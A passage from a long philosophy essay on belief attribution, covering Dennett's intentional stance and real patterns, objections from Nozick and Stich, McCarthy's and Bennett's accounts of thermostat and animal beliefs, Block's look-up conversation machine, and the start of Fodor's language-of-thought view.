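The pattern is still real with nine wrong dots, though, because Dennett requires only that a shorter description exist, whether or not anyone has thought of it. There are about 27.5 billion ways to choose nine dots out of 64. If we number these choices in advance, we can specify which nine are wrong in 35 bits, for a total of 48. If 32 dots are wrong, even this method takes 61 bits for the mistakes and 74 altogether, so the blocks no longer help.

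For many purposes we don't need an exact copy. "Blocks of eight, with about 3 per cent of the dots wrong" is good enough for betting on the next dot. "Ruth catches the 8.52 on working days" is a similar description. It ignores the day she had flu, but anyone who relies on it to predict what she will do will usually be right.

Dennett's more ambitious example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. A single law determines each cell's next state from its eight neighbours. If exactly two of them are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it is on at the next step, and otherwise it is off. Some groups of five cells, called gliders, move diagonally across the grid, and in principle someone could build a computer out of gliders and other such pieces and have it play chess. It might need about ten trillion cells.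 An observer could predict the computer's behaviour by applying the law to every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by noticing that it was playing chess and looking for White's best move. The second method is far shorter, although it fails if the program plays badly or a stray glider damages the machine.

Everything in the Game of Life is visible, so an observer who treats the chess player as wanting to win is describing cells she can already see, not guessing at a hidden part. It is harder to be sure that this is all we are doing when we treat people this way, because much of what produces their behaviour is hidden.

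### The Martians and the stockbroker

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett by imagining Martians far cleverer than we are. They could use physics to predict everything we do, down to the ink marks that record the day's share prices, without attributing beliefs or desires to us. If being a believer means being predictable from the intentional stance, we seem to be believers only for observers as limited as ourselves.

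Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. In his example, they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. But he could have dialled with another finger, phrased the order differently or asked a colleague to place it, and the effect on the market would have been almost the same. The Martians miss the pattern if they don't see that indefinitely many other movements would have done equally well.

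One could object that the Martians wouldn't miss this, since they could calculate what would have happened if the broker had used his other hand or placed the order in any other way. But the result would be an endless list of movements with much the same effect, and physics alone wouldn't give them a short description of what belongs on it, such as "He ordered 500 shares." *Real Patterns* therefore improves the argument of ten years earlier. Even if the Martians know every fact about what would have happened, the pattern is real because it allows a far shorter description than theirs.

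Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. The human overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone with her husband, who is bringing his boss home within the hour, and hears her ask him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating the whole journey, including the moment when the car brakes at a junction and avoids a collision, and the human's success looks like magic to him.

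The generality problem applies to Ruth's senses as well as her movements, and the intentional stance treats both the same way. The many signs that the 8.52 has arrived belong together because each gives a reasonable person in her position grounds for thinking it has come. If she has good reason to think the train pulling in is going to Manchester, we predict that she will stay where she is.

This explains how we manage without a list of stimuli, but it doesn't define "expects" in physical terms, which is what Chisholm asked for. Dennett accepts that we can't say what someone believes without assuming something about her desires, or the other way round. He thinks three things keep the circle from being empty: the creature's need to survive, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. So he could agree with Chisholm that we can't translate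 talk of expectations into talk of movements, but he would deny that expectations must therefore be something more than the pattern in behaviour.

### Predictions that can fail

Dennett gave this lecture standing at a lectern, and he used it to raise the emptiness objection against himself. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and that desire would stay put, and the lectern does. But we already knew that it wasn't going anywhere, and we chose its attitudes to fit. The intentional stance gives us no prediction about the lectern that we didn't have before, and Dennett says that this is what disqualifies it. (Thermostats are a harder case.)

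If Ruth's neighbour follows Dennett's procedure, he estimates her degree of belief in rain, *p*, and her dislike of getting wet, *u*, before she reaches the door. He couldn't separate the two just by watching her take an umbrella. She has heard a forecast that gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, so he sets *p* at 0.8. She is wearing suede shoes, so he sets *u* at 8, in units where the nuisance of carrying the umbrella is 1. Then *p* × *u* is 6.4, which is more than 1, so he predicts that she will take it. If she doesn't, at least one of his assumptions was wrong.

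The neighbour may decide that Ruth can't have heard the forecast. Dennett admits that when a prediction fails, we usually revise what we think the person knew or wanted before we question her rationality. But if Ruth didn't hear the forecast, she should also have left the washing out. A neighbour who keeps defending his interpretation will need increasingly strange explanations. Dennett gives the example of someone who insists that a woman didn't believe a gun was loaded because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates.

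Dennett had already answered Skinner along these lines in 1971. He predicted that if you asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. Anyone could test this prediction, and it could turn out false.

He also argued that Skinner's own experiments depended on the intentional stance. In one of his examples, a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose, and the experimenter moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned a series of movements, it would take four steps and poke its nose into the air, but we expect it to take a fifth step. A behaviourist may reply that the mouse has learned to get the bar down by whatever movements work. Dennett answers with the example of a man who is trained to press a button under the longer of two drawings and then shown the Müller-Lyer illusion,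 in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal. If he had learned to respond to the drawing that *is* longer, the illusion shouldn't fool him, but we expect him to choose the one that *looks* longer. Dennett describes these as thought experiments, but their outcomes are hard to doubt.

So attributions can have content that goes beyond the act they explain. But Dennett agreed with Skinner that intentional theory is, in Dennett's phrase, "vacuous as psychology", because it assumes rationality, which a psychologist has to explain. The prediction about mathematicians works because they are good enough at arithmetic to get the answer and want to get it right. It would work equally well for any Martians we could talk to, so we can't learn from it how a human brain multiplies.

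A scientist who says that one part of the brain sends a message to another is assuming that the second part can read it, as if a little man sat there. Dennett compared this assumption to a loan, which the scientist repays by describing a mechanism that does the job without understanding anything. He thought that researchers in artificial intelligence already worked this way, starting with the problem of getting a computer to consider the right information and finishing with a program. Skinner refused to make such assumptions, but Dennett thought that making them was the most promising way to find the mechanism.

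### The boy at the lemonade stand

Stich objects that people aren't rational enough for the intentional stance. When a boy selling lemonade gives him two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. An astronaut may put his craft into a spin because he has forgotten to allow for the gravity of an asteroid visible through his window. An ideally rational agent would never make such mistakes. If we could attribute only the beliefs of such an agent, Stich says, we couldn't describe these mistakes, and psychologists who study errors in reasoning would be talking nonsense.

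Dennett might instead say that "rational" just means whatever natural selection has favoured. Stich thinks this would make the assumption of rationality useless. An animal that falls ill once after eating a berry, and then avoids everything that looks similar, will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but it may do very well if there is plenty of other food. So to find out what an animal "ought" to believe in this sense, we would have to study its body, surroundings and history, and the intentional stance was supposed to spare us that work. Stich also doubts that there is always an answer, for example about whether a frog ought to believe that an insect is flying off to the right or only that there is some food over there.

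In 1971, Dennett compared human error to bad chess. If a population of poor players make on average three illegal moves a game without noticing, they are still playing chess and getting away with illegal moves, rather than playing a different game whose rules allow three of them. He argued that people who contradict themselves likewise fall short of the standard for belief, rather than having a looser standard of their own. To predict their mistakes, he thought, we should stop talking about beliefs and move to the design stance.

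The first half of this seems right, but the second half doesn't. "He always forgets about your knight when you move your queen" usefully predicts a mistake, and it is about chess and what someone forgets. In a footnote that Stich quotes, Dennett uses almost the same example. He grants that we do predict lapses this way, but he calls the generalisations behind such predictions loose and says they would turn into design-stance predictions if anyone supported them rigorously.

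His later reply is better. In *True Believers* he says that we start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards as circumstances require. In another 1981 paper, which Stich quotes, he agrees that people also rely on what they have learned about one another's weaknesses, but he insists that they add this information to a framework for working out what it is rational to believe and do. In the lemonade stand case, we would assume that the boy wants to give the right change, knows what the coins are worth and is unreliable at subtraction. This assumption falls short of perfect rationality, but it still lets us predict that he will make more mistakes with awkward sums than with easy ones, and that he will correct himself if we count the coins out with him.

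Stich thinks we do something simpler, which is to compare other people with ourselves. He imagines Oscar, a safety engineer who fails to prevent an explosion. Oscar's data logically implied danger, but showing this required a theorem that wasn't proved until six months later. Nobody blames him. Otto, who works at the same factory, has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. He sees the light flash and does nothing, and he says it never occurred to him to give the order. We suspect he is hiding something. Each man failed to draw a conclusion that followed from his beliefs, and an ideally rational agent would have drawn both. We treat the two men differently because we can imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's.

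Stich is probably right about how we attribute beliefs. Dennett can reach the same attributions only by adding information about which conclusions people find hard to draw, and the ideal of perfect rationality doesn't supply that information. The objection is weaker against his account of what beliefs are. If Oscar's and Otto's beliefs are patterns in what they do, it doesn't much matter whether we find those patterns by imagining a perfect reasoner or by imagining ourselves in their place.

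Dennett thinks that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, the interpretation that works best may not settle exactly what they believe. When it doesn't, he says, no hidden fact settles it either.

### Useful predictions and true ones

A false theory can make good predictions. Sailors, for example, can navigate well by assuming that the stars move round the earth. Dennett once called beliefs "idealized fictions" that we use to predict and explain action, which raises the question of whether he thinks attributions of belief are true or merely convenient.

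By 1991 Dennett held that belief attributions are true. He argues that folk psychology succeeds because it represents things accurately. Similarly, a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart shows where the rocks are. He contrasts folk psychology with astrology, which doesn't succeed at all. Nobody has become rich by betting on the patterns that astrologers describe. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett (1993) says that Dennett should stop talking about a "stance", since the word makes him sound less of a realist than he is.

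On this account, "Ruth expects the 8.52" is true because there is a pattern in her behaviour that it helps to describe. It is useful for the same reason, so its usefulness isn't what makes it true. This answers the charge as long as the attribution is only about the pattern. The sailors' theory is false because it is also about what moves round what. If the attribution is also about the cause of Ruth's behaviour, it could be false however well it predicts what she does.

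Dennett's test also allows more than one pattern in the same data. Suppose two people each interpret the behavior of a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, and each allows for some errors. One correctly predicts that she will order the lobster and the other is right about something else, but over the years they do equally well. They may disagree even about whether she will take her own life, and Dennett holds that the outcome wouldn't necessarily show which interpretation was better. Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks the comparison makes the problem look too easy, since a forecast in Fahrenheit never conflicts with the same forecast in Celsius.

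It is hard to say how often two good interpretations of the same person differ, but there is so much evidence about most people that they will rarely differ over anything important. Dennett calls the possibility practically negligible for human beings. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much of a realist *Real Patterns* makes Dennett, and proposes a stricter test, in which we also ask how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If a system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program should be able to compute the interpretation.

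Stich's best argument against Dennett relies on an exception that Dennett himself made. In 1980 Dennett wrote that hardly any discovery about the brain could show that people have no beliefs, except in science-fiction cases, such as the discovery that some "people" are puppets that Martians control remotely. Stich asks why this should be an exception, since the puppets are as predictable from the intentional stance as anyone else. If they aren't believers, then being a believer must depend on more than predictable behaviour.

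When a Martian controls a puppet by radio, Dennett could say that the pattern in the puppet's behaviour is real but belongs to the Martian. If someone jams the signal, the puppet collapses, and an observer who knew about the Martian would have predicted this. So on the best interpretation, the beliefs belong to the Martian, or to the Martian and the puppet together. That seems a good answer, but it relies on facts about where the behaviour comes from, so even on Dennett's view we may need to know something about the mechanism before we can say whose beliefs they are.

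### What still needs an inner explanation

Dennett always thought that people's internal workings mattered. At the end of *True Believers* he asks why the intentional stance works on people. His easy answer is that evolution designed us to believe and want roughly what we ought to. The hard answer would describe how the machinery produces this result, and on this he writes, "We just do not know."

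Dennett distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The first is that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behaviour, which he regards as beyond doubt. The second is that this pattern is produced by another pattern in the brain with roughly the same structure. On the most popular version of the second claim, each belief corresponds to a brain state whose parts match the words of a sentence, so that people think in an inner language. The stockbroker's order is evidence for the first claim but does not settle the second.

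In 1981 Dennett expected that some version of the inner language would turn out to exist. He reasoned that when engineers give a system even ten per cent more to deal with, its complexity tends to grow many times over. The brain is finite but keeps learning new words and skills almost without limit, so it must represent things very efficiently. Human language is the only known example of a system that can do this. He admitted in a note that every existing model of an inner language had the same explosion of complexity, which leaves the argument rather weak.

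By 1991 Dennett was more interested in showing how a neat pattern could come from an untidy process. He made another picture of five black bars, this time without a rule for where they begin and end. He scattered black dots thickly around five lines and more thinly between them. Then he repeatedly dropped a window three dots high onto random places and gave all three dots the colour of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges gradually appeared. Dennett suggests that language sharpens beliefs in a similar way. When someone asks Ruth whether the Leeds train is due, she has to answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and her answer may be much more definite than anything in her brain. Similarly, an opponent may be right that a chess program likes to bring its queen out early even if no line of the program specifies this.

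So we can't infer an inner language from the tidiness of what people say and do, though there may still be one.

Dennett also has an answer to a question that brain research seemed unable to settle: what would make a state of Jones's brain an expectation of his *aunt*? He says that only its role in regulating the behaviour of an intentional system could make something a representation. We first find that Jones's behaviour makes sense if he expects his aunt, and then we interpret the state by what it contributes to that behaviour. If Dennett is right, nobody could determine the state's content by examining the state alone, however closely.

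## Telling believers from thermostats and look-up tables, 1976–1991

Dennett disqualified the lectern because attributing beliefs to it lets us predict nothing we didn't already know. A thermostat is harder to dismiss because its behavior changes with the temperature, and we can correctly predict that it will turn on the heating by saying that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. But if that is all it takes to have a belief, calling something a believer tells us very little about it.

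### Three beliefs and a goal

The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that thermostats have beliefs. He had been drafting the paper since 1976 and admitted that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy.

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the chosen temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He gives it one goal, that the room should be OK, and three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He gives it no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. Nor does he require it to understand the concept "too cold", because those words are part of our language, not the thermostat's. If someone cuts the wires to the furnace, McCarthy would still say that the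 thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, since saying so may help whoever has to make the repair.

McCarthy conceded that we can understand a thermostat without attributing beliefs to it. Attributing beliefs becomes more useful as machines become more complicated. When it was too hot upstairs in his house, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken; a valve had stuck. He also discussed time-sharing systems, which divide one large computer among many users. If such a system won't run someone's program, perhaps it believes that he has just had a turn, or that he has used up his quota. An engineer can often test these guesses while knowing little about how the system works inside. She could in principle work out its behavior from a complete listing of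 the program, but she usually can't observe its current state, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly.

### Judging beliefs all together

McCarthy thought that belief had been hard to define because philosophers used too few kinds of definition. He added two.

One of McCarthy's methods is to define a concept relative to an approximate theory. Suppose two ski instructors disagree about why a pupil fell. One says he wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees, and the other says he should have put his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first was right. They can settle this because they share a theory of skiing in which the bend of the knees can change while everything else stays the same. In the real world, bending his knees might also have shifted his weight, so the question may have a definite answer only within the theory. McCarthy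 thought the same was true of "it did that deliberately", which means roughly that the machine would have done something else if its intentions had been different. Such a concept can be precise enough where we use it, even if we can't define it for every possible state of the world.

The other kind is second-order definition. Let B(s, p) mean that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. For one particular thermostat, we can simply list which sentence goes with which state. McCarthy thought that nobody could write down a single B for every machine, so he proposed criteria for deciding whether a given B is a good one. He wrote this as β(W, M, B), which says that B is a good account of the beliefs of machine M in world W. The criteria apply to all of a machine's beliefs together. A good B should, as far as possible, meet these conditions:

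- the beliefs include the more obvious consequences of some of the others;
- new beliefs come from observation, inference or communication, and the whole set doesn't change too quickly;
- the beliefs are consistent;
- the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals;
- if the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless lying serves one of its goals;
- no smaller set of beliefs would explain the machine's behaviour and changes of state equally well.

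The last condition deals with stones and lecterns. They don't do anything, so an account that gives them no beliefs explains their behaviour completely.

It matters that we judge the beliefs together. Suppose someone swaps "too hot" and "too cold" in the thermostat's list. The thermostat now turns on the heat when it believes the room is too hot, which is irrational. We could make it rational again by adding a belief that furnaces cool rooms, but then it would have more beliefs than before, including two false ones that nothing it has observed explains. The original list is therefore better, even though each belief on the new list is possible by itself.

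Two lists of a machine's beliefs might sometimes be equally good. McCarthy held that the machine believes whatever all the reasonably good lists agree on. He expected serious ties to be rare, and compared the problem to solving a cryptogram, where two different solutions almost never fit unless the message is very short.

Dennett pointed out that a thermostat connected to different equipment could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about the device makes its state a belief about temperature in particular. He imagined improving it so that it could also recognise shivering people, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. The more we add, the fewer other jobs it could do, and the better our reasons for saying that its beliefs are about heat.

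### Starting the numbers at two

Dennett's procedure for predicting a system attributes beliefs, desires and rationality to it all at once. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, McCarthy (1979) wasn't convinced that a system with beliefs must also have goals, and he guessed that much more partial attributions would be reasonable. A program that plans trips, for example, has to keep track of what an airline's reservation computer knows, but it could do this without considering what the computer wants. In a longer paper, he suggested that such a program might even treat books as having a passive form of knowledge.

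He also thought we could still describe a system in intentional terms when it fails to be rational. If an alarm clock runs slow, we can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or transistors. Similarly, we can often predict a person's failures from a false belief, or from stubborn pursuit of a minor aim that conflicts with a major one.

McCarthy suspected that Dennett had set the standard too high because he wanted to convince behaviourists that intentional descriptions were worth using. He compared this to starting the number system at 2 to convince sceptics that numbers are useful. He would count a thermostat as a 1, or perhaps a 2. But he was stricter than Dennett about *which* beliefs a machine has. He thought the chess programs of the time had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general. None could represent the thought that Black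 had a weak pawn and that White might cramp Black's position by attacking it.

The comparison with numbers is a persuasive reason to begin a theory of belief with simple cases, but it doesn't show what a thermostat's beliefs add to an ordinary description of the thermostat. McCarthy's best answer is that the same three beliefs apply to thermostats that measure and represent temperature in many different ways. However, a description that doesn't mention beliefs, such as "it turns on the heat when the room is a degree too cold", also applies to all of them.

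### One mechanism or many

Jonathan Bennett thought there was something to learn from describing a thermostat as a believer, although he considered the description false. Like people and animals, a thermostat can at least be described as doing something because it wants a result and thinks the action will produce it. Not every machine fits even that description. Ned Block had described a drinks machine that sells a Coke for a dime. After someone puts in a nickel, the machine enters a state in which one more nickel buys the Coke, and Block called this state a simple analogue of wanting a nickel. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations* (1991), Bennett objects that the machine never does anything in order to get a nickel.

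A thermostat's trouble is different. We can say that it does what it can to keep the room near 68 degrees, but we can also say that its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70. The second statement covers all the same behaviour and describes a single mechanism. Bennett says that the mechanistic account should win whenever this happens, because it relies on principles that are deeper and apply more widely. His unity condition, which he first proposed in 1976, says that a system really acts on beliefs and desires only if some class of its inputs and outputs

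- falls under a single intentional account, on which the system acted as it did each time because it thought that this was the way to get a certain kind of thing; and
- doesn't fall under any one mechanistic generalisation.

Bennett calls a generalisation mechanistic if all its inputs belong to one *sensory* kind and all its outputs to one *motor* kind. Inputs of one sensory kind are alike in themselves, as whiffs of the same chemical are. Outputs of one motor kind use the same muscles in the same way. Members of a kind can vary in a few respects, such as the direction of a movement.

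Inputs can also belong to one *evidential* kind, if they are all evidence of the same thing. A rustle in the grass, a scent and a pair of ears above a tussock are all evidence of a rabbit. Outputs belong to one *instrumental* kind if they are all likely to bring about the same result. Digging, chasing and lying in wait can all get the animal a rabbit. These kinds depend on how things affect the animal, not on how they affect us. We may see only that various animals nearby are frightened, but if our subject is detecting one smell that they all give off, its inputs are of one sensory kind.

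| System | Inputs | Outputs | One mechanistic generalisation for all of them? | Unity condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Its own temperature | Its switch opens or closes | Yes: the switch closes at 66 and opens at 70 | Not met |
| Chameleon with a simple fly-catching reflex | A fly at a certain distance and in a certain direction | Its tongue shoots out in that direction | Yes: the fly's position controls the tongue | Not met |
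| Animal that hunts rabbits in many ways | Various smells, sounds and sights | Running, digging, swimming, keeping still | No: the inputs share only what they are evidence of, and the outputs only what they are likely to achieve | Met |

Bennett's point is about what we would say if real chameleons were as simple as the one in the table, so it doesn't require that they are. When we watch a chameleon catch a fly, we may think that it wants the fly and knows how to get it. Bennett thinks we would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" if we then learned that one simple mechanism links the fly's position to the tongue.

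The example of the hunting animal changes what we can conclude from the generality problem. Chisholm couldn't define Jones's expectation in terms of stimuli, partly because the signs of his aunt's arrival have no sensory feature in common. If they had one, Bennett could describe what Jones does in response to that feature and leave out the aunt. Their variety is therefore evidence that attributing the expectation to Jones captures something no mechanistic summary does. It still doesn't give us a definition, because the phrase that covers all the signs, "evidence that his aunt has come", is itself intentional.

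The same variety helps answer the emptiness objection. Suppose we have seen a fox catch rabbits by scent and by sound, and by chasing them and lying in wait. Now it finds fresh droppings at the mouth of a burrow. A list of its past responses doesn't include a response to droppings, but if the fox hunts rabbits by whatever means it thinks will work, we can predict that it will go after this rabbit somehow.

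### Testing for leopards

The unity condition also suggests how to test an attribution. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, imagines an animal that makes a certain movement whenever it encounters a certain smell. The smell usually comes from leopards, and the movement usually gets the animal away from them. To find out whether the animal is trying to escape from leopards or just responding to the smell, we give it evidence of leopards without the smell, and set up situations where it needs a different movement to escape. It may need several trials to learn. If it keeps avoiding leopards where the rule linking the smell to the movement fails or doesn't apply, we have some reason to attribute a belief about leopards.

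Bennett uses the same method to decide *what* an animal believes or wants. A monkey that gives its leopard cry may want the other monkeys to believe that a leopard is nearby, or it may just want them to climb a tree. If climbing is the right response every time it calls, the simpler explanation is enough. To conclude that the monkey wants the others to believe something, we would need cases in which the cry gets them to do a variety of things that have nothing in common except being appropriate when a leopard is near. Sometimes calling when the others are already up trees isn't enough, since the monkey may just want them to stay there. By this standard, Bennett thinks we are unlikely ever to be entitled to say that a nonhuman animal has tried to make another believe something.

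We can also use the method to identify mistakes. If a lizard sometimes snaps up bark that the wind blows past it, we could say that it mistook the bark for a fly, or that it just wanted something small and dark. Bennett suggests looking at what else it does. If it catches flies in other ways but ignores every other chance to eat bark, we have reason to say that it wanted a fly and made a mistake. A thermostat has no other ways of pursuing warmth, so we can't check its supposed errors like this.

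### Davidson, Peacocke and Joe

Donald Davidson took Bennett to mean that an animal could lose its beliefs because somebody discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that whether the animal has beliefs depends on whether there is such a mechanism, not on whether anyone knows about it, so the discovery would show that the animal had never had the beliefs.

But if we know so little about animals' nervous systems, how can we be confident that no single mechanism produces everything they do? Bennett answers that an animal that runs, climbs, digs and keeps still in pursuit of food uses many different muscles, and uses some of them in different ways, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells. It is reasonable to infer, even without looking inside, that no one mechanism produces all this behavior.

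The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that the condition would rule out a creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett distinguishes two such creatures. If it makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, he sees no strong intuition that it has thoughts about flies. If it makes one kind of movement in response to many different clues, it does seem to have them, but then its inputs are varied enough to meet the condition. (He dismisses the opposite case, in which one simple stimulus sets off many different movements that each happen to suit the circumstances, as magic.)

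This seems a good reply, but it relies on a judgement about the first creature that Peacocke evidently didn't share. Bennett's case rests instead on the view that an intentional explanation is justified alongside a chemical one only if it groups things that chemistry doesn't. This is a matter of degree. An account that covers thousands of mechanisms is fully justified, and one that covers only a few is "permissible but not very good".

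Bennett later noticed a gap in his own account. Suppose Joe hates about forty cities, which happen to be all the cities he knows that have a ward system. He has a different reason for hating each one, and none involves the wards. "Joe hates cities with ward systems" is true of the cities he knows, but it doesn't help us predict what he will think of the next one. Similarly, an animal might by coincidence contain many separate mechanisms that each get it food. If so, seeing some of them at work would give us no reason to expect others, and "it wants food" would explain nothing. Bennett therefore adds that the mechanisms must be there *because* they get the animal food. Evolution can bring this about, and so could a designer, or the animal may learn from experience what works.

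### Aunt Bertha on tape

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that could hold any conversation but, in his view, had no thoughts. He was attacking an idea drawn from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block first improved the idea by removing the judge, who might be gullible or prejudiced. In the improved version, something is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, not being clever.

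Earlier objections to behaviourism didn't refute this. They mostly showed that someone can have a mental state without expressing it. For example, an intelligent person who keeps quiet still has the capacity to reply. It is much harder to see how something without intelligence could have that capacity.

Block builds his machine as follows:

1. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite.
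2. Programmers list every one in which the second speaker's replies are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha might say.
3. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
4. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues in this way for the rest of the hour.

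Because the list includes every remark the judge could make, the machine always has a sensible reply. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

Block's machine would be too large to build. He cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He also describes a version that stores one reply to each possible remark and branches only when the judge speaks. If the judge types fifty of the hundred sentences, this version still needs (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. Using a smaller vocabulary or imitating someone who gets bored and doesn't listen would reduce the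 number, but longer conversations would soon make the machine impossible again.

Block says that none of this matters, because he is discussing what intelligence *is*. If a machine could in principle have the capacity without the intelligence, they aren't the same thing. His view, which he calls "psychologism", is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He allows that Martians who thought quite differently from us could be fully intelligent, as long as they weren't looking up their answers.

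The argument threatens interpretationism too. We could predict what the machine would say by attributing Aunt Bertha's beliefs and desires to it, just as we could with her. If the machine has no thoughts, being predictable in this way isn't enough for having beliefs.

### What defenders of the stance can say

Dennett replied to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978. He suggested that an intelligent system must produce sensible replies without needing resources that multiply with every extra step, as the look-up machine does. Block answered that this condition is about how the system works inside, so Dennett had accepted psychologism. He added that it is unclear whether an intelligent system must avoid this growth altogether or only delay it for long enough. People may only delay it, so the stricter rule might exclude us, but the looser rule might count a smaller look-up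 machine as intelligent if it could delay the growth too.

Dennett can accept the first of these points. He had already allowed that people whom Martians control by radio might not be believers, a judgment that also depends on more than behaviour. And his condition is fairly weak, since it rules out only one hopelessly inefficient method. The second point is more awkward for him, but it doesn't help the machine in Block's paper, which could never exist in a universe like ours.

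Given that fact, one could also reply that sensible conversation can be excellent evidence of thought without constituting it. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, tries to reconcile philosophers' usual verdict, that passing the test isn't sufficient for intelligence, with the strong sense that a machine that passed it would be intelligent. Dennett, in *Turing's Brainchild*, defends the test as "just scientific" on the grounds that we should be able to observe thinking through its effects. If nobody could build the look-up machine, we needn't worry that a fluent speaker is one, at least in a long and varied conversation. But Block could accept all this, since it makes conversation a good test of thought and he argued against using it as a definition.

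A defender could also say that the beliefs belong to the programmers, just as the puppets' beliefs belong to the Martians. This works for the machine as Block first describes it, since somebody thought of each reply. It doesn't work for another version he mentions, in which the same tapes arise by cosmic accident. That machine has no programmers, but its replies are just as good.

### Does the unity condition exclude the machine?

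It may seem obvious that it does, because one short rule covers everything the machine says. The machine finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and types the next sentence.

But this isn't a mechanistic generalisation in Bennett's sense. Suppose the programmers imagine an Aunt Bertha who wants her nephew to come to Sunday lunch. In one conversation the machine mentions trifle, in another it complains of loneliness, and in a third it hints at a cheque. The remarks that prompt these replies have no particular words in common, and neither do the replies. We can group them under "It says whatever it thinks will get him to lunch", but not under the rule about matching, which would be equally true of a machine with only gibberish on its tapes. To predict the replies we have to add the tapes, which gives us a list with 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries instead of one generalisation with a few adjustable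 settings. Descartes thought that no machine could hold a separate arrangement for every situation that reason can deal with. Block's machine is an attempt to do that for conversation, and a system meets Bennett's condition by having a great many separate arrangements.

So the unity condition, as Bennett states it, doesn't exclude the machine. His requirement that the mechanisms not be there by coincidence excludes only a machine that came about by accident, not one whose programmers chose every reply because it was sensible.

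Bennett never said that his conditions were sufficient for having beliefs, and he mentions a further possibility that would distinguish real believers from the machine. In a real believer, two responses that serve the same goal may be more likely to share part of the physical route from input to output. Something similar should hold for responses that depend on the same belief. If the real Aunt Bertha believes that her nephew likes trifle, this affects what she says in thousands of possible conversations, and all of them would change if she learned that he hated it. In the machine, someone would have to find and rewrite each conversation separately. Its replies all depend on the same search mechanism, but two replies about trifle have no more in common inside the machine than a reply about trifle and one about the weather.

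This requirement would exclude the look-up machine for a better reason than its size. Anyone who adopts the requirement agrees with Block that what happens inside a system matters. But it requires only that many of Aunt Bertha's replies depend on something in her head, which need not be a sentence about trifle.

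## Stored representations or dispositions, 1975–2024

Jerry Fodor thought that Aunt Bertha has a sentence about trifle in her head. The sentence has parts and a grammar, as English sentences do, but it isn't in English. Her brain uses it in a certain way, and that is why she believes that her nephew likes trifle. Fodor set out the view in *The Language of Thought* (1975), and it became the best-known form of representationalism.

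### Sentences in the head

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998) states the view exactly. Applied to Ruth, it says that she believes that P if and only if there is a mental representation #P# such that

- Ruth stands in the relation B to #P#; and
- #P# means that P.

B is a computational relation, so it depends on what Ruth's brain does with the representation. Typically, perception or inference produces the sentences she believes, and these lead to further inferences and combine with her desires to produce action. Desiring is a different relation to the same kind of sentence. Philosophers often say that a sentence is in someone's "belief box" or "desire box", but the boxes stand for these different uses and needn't be places in the brain.

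According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor originally argued that the only plausible psychological theories of the time already assumed internal representations. A theory of decisions, for example, describes people as working out what each possible action would lead to and comparing the results, so it must assume that they can represent actions they haven't taken. Fodor later gave the simpler example that to think Marvin is melancholy is to represent him as melancholy, which nobody can do without having a representation of Marvin.

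This doesn't yet show that the representation is like a sentence, since pictures represent things too. But a picture of a blue box on top of a red one is also a picture of a red box underneath a blue one, and someone can judge that the blue box is on top without judging that the red box is underneath. It is also hard to draw the absence of a train.

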